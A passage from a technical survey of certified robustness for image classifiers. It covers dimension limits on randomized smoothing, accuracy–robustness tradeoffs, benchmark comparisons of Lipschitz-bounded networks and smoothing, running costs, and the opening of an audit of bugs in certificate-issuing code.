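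2. To hide a shift of length L, the noise has to be spread out in the direction of the shift. No interval of length L may hold more than δ of the probability, which makes the mean squared noise in that direction at least L²(1 − δ)/(200δ²).
3. An l-infinity attacker can add ε to some pixels and subtract it from others. At least d/2 such patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length at least ε√(d/2).
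4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared noise in these directions adds up to at least d/2 times the amount for one of them. Dividing the total by d gives the bound.

An l2 attacker can shift the image by only ε in any direction, so the noise per pixel doesn't have to grow with d. Against an l-infinity attacker it does, and the large noise can't be confined to a few pixels. If one removes the noisiest pixel, the same argument applies to the rest, and repeating this shows that 99% of the pixels need noise whose variance grows in proportion to d.

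The theorem establishes this growth rate, but its constant is loose, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize it. For ImageNet, ε = 8/255 and a lead of δ = 0.5, the theorem requires an average standard deviation of at least 0.61, not much more than the σ = 0.5 that people already use. Gaussian smoothing would need σ = 18 to certify that radius with vote shares of 75% and 25%, about 30 times the proven minimum.

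Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, bounded the radius directly. They assume that every pixel gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the certificate uses only the two highest vote shares. With two classes and a share of p for the winner, the l-infinity radius is at most

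σ/√(2d(1 − p))

The bound comes from a simple base classifier, which adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in the total, so the total's standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the total by εd, so an ε of about σ/√d is enough to shift the total by one standard deviation.

At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, no noise of this kind can certify more than 2.3 grey levels on ImageNet. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76, so better noise could improve the radius by a factor of about three at most. Some alternatives are far worse than Gaussian noise. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the shape of the l-infinity ball, certifies a radius below 2√3·σ/d, or 0.003 grey levels at σ = 0.5, regardless of how the votes are split.

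The bound on the radius depends on p, so a type of noise that the base classifier handles more accurately might still allow a larger radius. Kumar and colleagues tested several shapes of noise on CIFAR-10 and found that, for a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to p.

The most general result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They allow any noise, even noise that varies arbitrarily from image to image, and impose two requirements:

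- Robustness: if a class has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at an image, it still has at least 1/2 at every image within ε.
- Accuracy: for any two images at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose vote shares at the two images differ by at least ℓ.

Under l-infinity, if s is small enough compared with ℓ, then ε is at most a constant times (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/√d. The proof treats smoothing as a map from each image to the distribution of its noisy copies. The first requirement forces the distributions of nearby images to overlap heavily, and the second keeps those of distant images distinguishable. The map must therefore roughly preserve distances, and a classical result in geometry gives a lower bound on how much any such map distorts the l-infinity norm.

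All three results also cover the l_p norms between l2 and l-infinity. The l_p norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p, and l-infinity is its limit as p grows.

| Result | Noise covered | Scaling for p above 2 | Scaling for l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Any fixed distribution that works for every base classifier | Variance per pixel grows as d^(1−2/p) | Variance grows as d |
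| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, symmetric and identical in every pixel | Radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2−1/p) | Radius shrinks as 1/√d |
| Yang and colleagues | Any, even if it varies with the image | Radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2−1/p) | Radius shrinks as 1/√d |

Gaussian smoothing, with its certified radius divided by √d, already reaches these limits up to a constant factor. Another distribution does help against l1 attackers, who are limited in the sum of absolute pixel changes. Yang and colleagues found that noise drawn uniformly from a cube certified 49% of ImageNet images at an l1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. Even for l1 attacks, the certifiable radius does not grow with d.

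Kumar and colleagues recommended noise that adapts to the image, but Yang and colleagues' theorem also applies to such noise. Adapting Gaussian noise is difficult because, as *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows, two Gaussians of different widths become easier to tell apart as the dimension grows. On an ImageNet-sized image, making σ 1% larger lengthens the noise by about 3.9σ, while its length normally varies by only about 0.7σ. A base classifier could detect the difference from a single noisy copy. This is why Sun and colleagues' adaptive method has to keep σ constant throughout the certified ball.

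### Noisy pixels can still form a recognisable picture

These theorems don't settle how large the radius can be, because noise that overwhelms each pixel may still leave the picture recognisable. Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images should tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's height and width gives four times as many pixels, and averaging each block of four halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier could therefore tolerate twice the σ at the same vote share. The l2 radius and √d would both double, so the l-infinity radius, which is their ratio, would stay the same.

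This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because its accuracy requirement, which they call very mild, is stronger than image recognition needs. Under l-infinity, two images are 1 apart if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other, and the theorem requires even these two to remain distinguishable after noise is added. A classifier that separates cats from dogs can ignore such a difference.

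Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. With the same noise, the classifier's votes became more decisive as the resolution rose, enough to outweigh the growth of √d. But from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the typical l2 radius hardly rose, so the l-infinity radius fell almost in proportion to the sevenfold rise in √d. They point out that people use high-resolution images mainly for tasks that need the extra detail. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Still, the shrinking l-infinity radius is a problem on the datasets researchers care about.

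### Using more than the vote shares

The smoothing proof must hold for the worst base classifier with the observed vote shares, but more information about the base classifier can rule out that worst case. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that computes many statistics of the base classifier but took 100 times as long as the ordinary procedure. Other researchers used the size of the vote share's gradient and made only marginal gains.

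*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote under different noise. Suppose A gets 90% of the first vote. In the worst case, the region labelled A is a half-space whose edge lies only 1.28σ from the image. Typical Gaussian noise on an ImageNet picture has length 388σ, so this classifier makes many mistakes much closer to the image than a typical noisy copy. The second vote tests for such mistakes by using only the shorter noise. If the region were a half-space, A would still lose about a tenth of these votes, so a unanimous second vote rules out the half-space.

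If the base classifier makes essentially no mistakes under the shorter noise, the certified l2 radius is provably at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. Dividing by √d gives an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images grow. At σ = 0.5, this is about 2.6 grey levels. The theorem requires noise whose length varies much more than that of Gaussian noise.

In principle, a second vote could give the exact distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. With two classes, it is enough to draw the second sample from exactly the region that the base classifier labels A, but nobody knows this region for a real network.

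The practical gains have been modest. A finite number of votes can't prove that the base classifier never errs under the shorter noise, and if a small error rate is allowed for, the radius soon stops growing with √d. For networks trained with plain noise, Li and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 2 from 13.7% to 18.7%, with 100,000 votes split between the two distributions. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods still did as well or slightly better.

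Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the dimension instead. (Sun and colleagues' method has the same name but is unrelated.) They split each image into two smaller ones by taking opposite diagonals of every 2 by 2 block of pixels, smooth a separate classifier on each half, and add the vote shares. If the winning class has shares of at least p₁ and p₂, the radius is

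R = (σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

An attacker has to divide the change between the halves, and does best by splitting it equally. If both shares are 90% and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing with the same share. Each classifier sees only half the pixels, but neighbouring pixels are similar enough for this to work well. Combined with diffusion denoising, the method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 46.2% to 53.4%.

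The gain in radius is at most a factor of √2 for given vote shares, and converting to l-infinity still requires dividing by √d. The l2 bound that Xia and colleagues take from earlier work does not shrink with dimension when the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ. It multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and that radius grows like √d. They describe the l2 radius as shrinking like 1/√d, which seems to contradict the other results, but their plot shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d.

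Natural images may lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes work showing that, if so, reducing the dimension before smoothing improves the guarantee in theory.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. It has two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

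- One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals 3/√d times the class, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each of the 10,000 weak features is shifted only 0.03 towards the correct class, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 reverses the shift, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack, but its clean accuracy is 95%.

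The theorem shows that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. More data, a larger network or a better training method cannot raise this limit, because the most accurate predictions depend on features that a small change to the input can reverse. Whether natural images have this property is an open question.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* gives evidence that they are not, at least at the usual radii. The 2020 paper measured four image datasets and found that images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, with r much larger than the changes that attackers usually make. Its authors then proved that a classifier exists that is both fully accurate and robust at radius r. With two classes, one such classifier uses the sign of

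g(x) = ½·(distance from x to the nearest B − distance from x to the nearest A)

As in Leino and colleagues' argument for global bounds, the boundary lies midway between the classes. The function g is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value is at least r at every image of either class, so every image gets the right label and a certificate of radius r. This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because the Gaussian noise makes the classes overlap. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

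But g uses distances to every image in each class, including images nobody has collected. If g uses only a training set, a new photograph of a cat may lie closer to a picture of a dog in that set than to any picture of a cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the hard part is learning a robust classifier that does well on new images. Brau and colleagues report its finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. At that rate, a gain of 30 points would take 64 times as much data.

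Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit arbitrarily complicated decision boundaries. The signed distance to any boundary is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the same predictions as a classifier with that boundary. The accuracy lost in practice must therefore come from the data, the training or the particular architecture.

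The training loss determines which boundary the network learns. Suppose a simple boundary classifies 99 of 100 images correctly, each with a radius of 1, so its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 are both 99%. Bending the boundary to classify the last image correctly would bring it within 0.1 of that image and ten others, raising clean accuracy to 100% but lowering certified accuracy to 89%. A 1-Lipschitz function can have either boundary, and a loss with a higher temperature favours the simple one.

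Smoothing can also shrink a class's region even if the base classifier has drawn it correctly, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra et al., 2021) describes. Suppose the base classifier assigns class A to a ball of radius 100 in the space of ImageNet-sized pictures and class B to everything else. Noise with σ = 0.5 has length about 194, so nearly all noisy copies of even the central image fall outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier never returns A. Compact regions shrink most, so smoothing can lower accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Training the base classifier on noisy images doesn't always correct this.

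### Limits on methods and limits on classifiers

The 2020 theorems limit what smoothing can prove from vote shares, but they do not imply that l-infinity robustness is impossible on large images. Measuring the distances in g with the l-infinity norm gives an l-infinity certificate without dividing by √d. The shrinking regions that Mohapatra and colleagues describe are also specific to smoothing.

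The certified balls of correctly labelled images from different classes cannot overlap, so every classifier must lose some certified accuracy at radii above half the distance between the closest images from different classes. The separation found in the four image datasets suggests that the usual test radii are well below this limit, although it was measured on finite samples.

None of these theorems shows how close a trained network comes to its limit. The bounds on smoothing have loose constants, and the existence proofs don't supply a training procedure. A network that certifies 60% of its test images may be near the best any classifier could achieve with the same training data, or far below it.

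## Measured accuracy and radius on image benchmarks

LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz design described earlier, certifies up to 82% of CIFAR-10 test images at a small radius, but only 41% of ImageNet images at the same radius. Smoothed classifiers certify far more ImageNet images but need thousands of passes through the network for each one.

### The test protocol

Most papers report clean accuracy and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and some add Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The usual norm is l2, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

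Papers on the two methods rarely report accuracy at the same radii. Those on Lipschitz-bounded networks use 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), while those on randomized smoothing usually use 0.25 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 3.0 on ImageNet.

Smoothing papers also test fewer images, because certifying each one takes so long. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 images with 10,000 votes each, and Lei and colleagues certified 500 images with 10,000 or 100,000 votes each. Carlini and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set with 100,000 votes per image, which at their reported speed takes one graphics card two weeks for each noise level.

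If a classifier's true certified accuracy is 64%, a random sample of 500 images will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of it, and a sample of 1,000 within about 3. A two-point difference between papers that sampled different images may therefore be due to chance.

A model's certified accuracy also has to be read alongside its clean accuracy. Among Lipschitz-bounded networks trained without extra data, an AOL network has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is 71.6%. A LipNeXt model with 43.3% certified accuracy at that radius has a clean accuracy of 85.0%.

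Most randomized smoothing papers try noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result at each radius, so a single table row can describe three different classifiers. For example, Carlini and colleagues report 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier with 82.8% clean accuracy, and 54.3% at radius 1.0 for one with 77.1%. The 88.6% that often appears next to these results is the underlying classifier's accuracy on images without added noise.

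### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier designs on CIFAR-10. Some of the networks were also trained on CIFAR-10-style images generated by a diffusion model. All accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
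| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The Cayley network dates from 2021, so the best certified accuracy at 36/255 has risen by about 20 points in five years. LipNeXt's new architecture contributed fairly little of this gain. At nearly the same size and with the same training images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 at 108/255. When trained with generated images, BRONet comes within a point, at all three radii, of a LipNeXt model almost four times its size. Doubling LipNeXt again to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but raised certified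 accuracy at the two larger radii by less than one point.

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder. On CIFAR-100, the 512-million-parameter model reached 55.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 63.6% clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 256-million-parameter model, trained without generated images, reached 35.0% certified accuracy and 45.5% clean accuracy.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius:

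| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

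Training for the larger radius lowers the 2-billion-parameter model's clean accuracy by 16 points. Neither of the two networks has both the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% accuracy at radius 1.0, so a user has to choose between them.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads earlier work by about 3 points at a radius of 36/255, but they compare it with the version of BRONet trained without generated images. The version trained with them is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hu and colleagues didn't train LipNeXt on generated ImageNet images, so it's unclear whether the gains from model size and generated data would be additive.

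LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the 1-billion-parameter model goes through the training set in 8.9 minutes, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt also trains stably with 16-bit numbers, while LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision.

### Randomized smoothing

Lecuyer and colleagues' original method certified 16% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 in 2019. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% the same year, and better training raised this to 57% within a few years. The table below shows each classifier's clean accuracy in brackets, where the source gives it.

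| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 49.0 (67.0) | 37.0 (57.0) | 29.0 (57.0) | 19.0 (44.0) |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) |
| Denoising and classifying in one network (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Noise level chosen for each image (2025) | 60.6 (74.0) | 48.0 (74.0) | 33.6 (74.0) | 17.0 (74.0) |

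Neither of the 2025 methods beats Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoising at radius 0.5 or 1.0. Diffusion denoising is weaker at large radii, which require more noise. At radius 3.0, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best of the older methods, which train a classifier specially for noise.

Lei and colleagues' combined network does better at radii 1.5 and 2.0. They report an average gain over diffusion denoising, but they compared against their own re-run of that method, which used a weaker image classifier. The classifier was 81.35% accurate on clean images instead of 88.6%, and the re-run certified 61.0% at radius 0.5 instead of the published 71.1%. The comparison is a reasonable test of the two methods at similar model sizes, but it doesn't establish 64.0% as a record.

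Their best clean accuracy is 77.4%, but it isn't comparable with the other figures in the row because they fine-tuned a separate network for each noise level. Certifying a radius of 2.0 with 100,000 votes requires noise above σ = 0.5, which makes images much harder to recognise.

Sun and colleagues aim instead to cover small and large radii with one adaptive system, so the fairest comparison is with diffusion denoising at one fixed noise level. In their re-run with σ = 0.5, diffusion denoising had a clean accuracy of 74.4% and certified accuracies of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, all slightly higher than the adaptive system's. At radius 2.0 it certified nothing, because 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.6. The adaptive system certified 17.0% at that radius. Compared with Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method, it certified 7 points more at radius 1.0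 but 8 points less at 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods also depends on the radius. After fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. Lei and colleagues certified 73.4% and 61.4% at the same radii, but at 1.0 they certified more than Carlini and colleagues, 39.2% to 35.5%. At 0.75, an older method that combines ten networks still outperforms both, with 52.4%.

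Some recent papers contain much higher numbers. Lin and colleagues list 75.2% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for their Laplace-bridged method, but most of its radii can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier, as explained earlier. Their comparison also lists 74.0% for UCAN, a 2025 method that adds unequal amounts of noise to different pixels. Unequal noise certifies an ellipsoid, which can have a large volume even if its shortest axis, which limits the l2 radius, is small. A figure nearly twice as high as any other should be ranked only after checking how its radius was defined.

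### Comparing the families at the same radius

An image certified at radius 0.5 is also certified at every smaller radius, so certified accuracy never falls as the radius shrinks. This lets readers compare results from two papers even when they report different radii.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 71.1% at the smaller radius of 36/255. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255, so smoothing leads by at least 29.9 points, apart from sampling error. At radius 1.0, smoothing leads LipNeXt 54.3% to 22.4%.

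Part of this lead comes from data, because Carlini and colleagues' system uses models trained on extra images, while LipNeXt trained only on ImageNet. But Cohen and colleagues used no extra data in 2019 and still reached 37% at radius 1.0, well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. Their 49% at radius 0.5 also exceeds LipNeXt's figure at 36/255, a radius less than a third as large. Model size doesn't explain the gap either, since Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model (552 million parameters) and classifier (305 million) together have less than half of LipNeXt's 2 billion parameters.

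The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10. At radius 108/255, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images and smoothing at least 65.5%. At 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 81.7% and smoothing at least 79.3%, so either could be ahead. Linear interpolation between LipNeXt's published results gives about 72% at radius 0.25, compared with 79.3% for smoothing.

These CIFAR-10 results also rely on different kinds of extra data. The smoothed classifier was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, while LipNeXt used generated pictures. Without extra data, the best smoothing result is 60.4% at radius 0.5, and the best Lipschitz result is AOL's 49.0% at radius 108/255. Smoothing therefore leads by at least 11 points at 108/255, because its accuracy at this smaller radius is at least 60.4%.

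A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic, while smoothing usually allows a 0.1% chance of error for each image. Hu and colleagues argue that this is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it would take far more votes. Whether it is too high depends on the application, but the claim about votes seems overstated, since with the same number of votes, a much lower chance of error shortens the radius only slightly.

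### Running cost

The strongest case for Lipschitz-bounded networks is that each certificate needs only one pass. Smoothing is still slow despite faster hardware, because networks have also grown. With 100,000 votes, an ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019. In 2026, Lin and colleagues needed 123.5 seconds with a newer network on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

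Lei and colleagues timed several smoothing methods on one A800 GPU. Diffusion denoising took 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 votes. Their smaller network took 6 seconds with 10,000 votes and 53 seconds with 100,000. The extra votes raised certified accuracy by at most one point at any radius, so 10,000 is enough for most purposes. Their deeper network took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 votes and certified 5.6 points more at radius 1.0.

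The difference in cost matters most for tasks with many outputs. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example "road" or "pedestrian". Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built 1-Lipschitz networks for this task. Their certificate limits how many pixels an attacker can flip with a change of length ε:

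1. Compute a certified radius for each pixel from its own margin. Pixels that are already wrong get a radius of zero.
2. Sort the pixels from the smallest radius to the largest.
3. Add up the squares of the radii until the next one would take the sum above ε². The number of pixels counted so far is the most that the attacker can make wrong.

Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and ε = 0.35. The first three squares add up to 0.09, which is below ε² = 0.1225, but the fourth would bring the sum to 0.25. At most three pixels can be wrong, so at least a quarter stay correct. We can add the squares because the pixels' scores are separate entries in the network's output, and the length of the whole change in output is at most ε. The true number of wrong pixels may be smaller, since there may be no change to the image that produces exactly this change in the scores.

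Sorting takes little time compared with the pass through the network. Massena and colleagues certified 1,024 by 1,024 pixel street scenes in less than 0.1 seconds each on an A100, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates. One of the more elaborate smoothing methods for segmentation took 1,204 seconds per image. A car has to detect pedestrians much faster than that, so Lipschitz bounds may be the only practical choice of the two for driving, even if smoothing would certify more with unlimited time.

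### What drives progress

Hu and colleagues tested how model size affects certified accuracy at radius 1.0, using 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They varied the width (the number of channels) while keeping 32 layers, and then varied the number of layers while keeping a width of 2,048.

| Width, 32 layers | Clean | Certified | Layers, width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
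| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Each step down either column roughly doubles the number of parameters. Doubling by adding width raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points every time, with no sign of slowing. Doubling by adding depth seems to stop helping at around 64 layers. But Hu and colleagues list the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 twice, at 26.8% in the depth series and 28.9% in a third series. They don't explain the difference, so the plateau may not be real. The third series fixed the size at a billion parameters and varied the shape from 8 to 128 layers. All its results were within 1.4 points of one another, and 32 layers did best.

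Increasing model size alone looks like a slow way for Lipschitz-bounded networks to match smoothing's accuracy. On the full ImageNet, doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.0. At that rate, matching smoothing's 54.3% would take about 25 more doublings.

Enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy when training data is scarce. In the CIFAR-10 table, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, trained without generated images, raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns large margins on its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

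More training data has raised certified accuracy for both Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255, without enlarging the network. On the same dataset, extra data raised the certified accuracy of SmoothAdv, an adversarially trained smoothing method, from 67.4% to 74.9% at radius 0.25, but only from 38.3% to 39.6% at radius 1.0.

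In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. They trained networks on subsets of the data, doubling the number of passes whenever they halved the number of images, so that every network had the same amount of computation. Training for longer on the same data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

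The 5-point rule can't hold indefinitely. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It started near chance with very little data, rose steadily with each doubling of the data, and flattened as it approached 100%. Convolutional and fully connected networks reached similar results after long training, although convolutions greatly help ordinary image classifiers.

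Prach and Lampert also checked whether the networks were too limited. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network could certify almost every CIFAR-10 training image at radius 1.0, but it did much worse on test images. Another 1-Lipschitz architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss. The networks can therefore fit the training set robustly and can generalise well without robustness, but they fail to combine robustness with good generalisation.

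They explain this with an invented dataset. Each input has 26 large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the class. A random table with 2²⁶ entries, about 67 million, assigns a class to each combination of the large features. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the table instead. A classifier that had the whole table would be both robust and always right, but a million training examples reveal at most 1.5% of it, so a robust classifier trained on them would have to guess on almost every new input.

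CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. The first 512 directions contain 98% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only the remaining 2% still reached about 85% accuracy. Changes along those directions are too small for a robust classifier to rely on. When Prach and Lampert kept the 16 strongest directions and all those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 35%.

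This also helps explain why network size matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Existing networks can already fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images robustly, but ImageNet has over a million, so a larger network can still improve the fit.

### Certified and empirical robustness

The highest published scores under attack are mostly for a different norm. The best empirical result on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite is 74% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, from a 2024 study of adversarial training. The model trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The same study predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take around 10³⁰ operations.

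LipNeXt's 81.7% and 55.8% are not directly comparable with these figures because they are l2 results at much smaller radii. An l2 certificate must reach a radius of 1.74 to cover the usual l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10, and at 1.75 Sun and colleagues' adaptive system certified only 8.8% of the images. This is a valid l-infinity guarantee, but the gap between 8.8% and 74% greatly overstates the accuracy lost by requiring a proof. An l2 ball that contains the whole l-infinity cube also includes many changes that an l-infinity attacker isn't allowed to make, and the two systems were trained against different threats.

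For a single model and norm, accuracy under attack lies between certified accuracy and clean accuracy, so the gap between certified and empirical robustness can't exceed clean accuracy minus certified accuracy. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt model has a clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, which limits its gap to 11.0 points at radius 36/255, 24.1 at 72/255 and 36.9 at 108/255. A better proof for this network could raise its certified accuracy by at most these amounts.

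### From a benchmark to a deployed classifier

A benchmark table can show the best of several configurations, but an operator has to pick one. In Sun and colleagues' re-run of diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10, the classifier with noise level σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5, but 0% at radius 1.0. Raising σ to 0.5 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 28.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 73.5%.

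Benchmark images also come from the same source as the training images. If a hospital installs a new scanner, the certificates for the new images remain valid, but the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a useful radius may be quite different. To measure that share again, someone has to label a sample of the new images.

Researchers use standard radii such as 36/255 because earlier papers did. This makes results easy to compare, but the radii aren't based on estimates of what an attacker could do to a particular camera or file. For a given application, the right radius might be ten times larger, or l2 distance might be the wrong measure.

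Certified accuracy is also an average over images that nobody selected to make the classifier fail. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 81.7%, the other 18.3% of test images lack a correct, certified answer, and an attacker who can choose which image to submit will look for one like those.

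## Audits of the code that issues certificates

Computer programs produce every certified accuracy in the benchmark tables. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as something established "by computation on the deployed model", but the theorems describe a network and a certifier that calculate with exact real numbers. Real programs contain mistakes and usually calculate with floating-point numbers. The common 32-bit kind keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation to fit. A certificate can therefore be false because of a bug or because of rounding in either the certifier or the network.

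### Two bugs and a rounding fault

Tobler and colleagues examined the code that Leino and colleagues released for certifying GloRo nets. They found two bugs and a rounding fault, any of which an attacker can use to obtain false certificates.

The first bug is in power iteration, the routine that estimates how much each layer can stretch a vector. The routine repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and rescales it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, which matters only when the weights are tiny. If a layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length after one round is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the number added to it. The code computed a Lipschitz constant of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ for this layer, about 6% too low, so the certified radii were about 6% too large.

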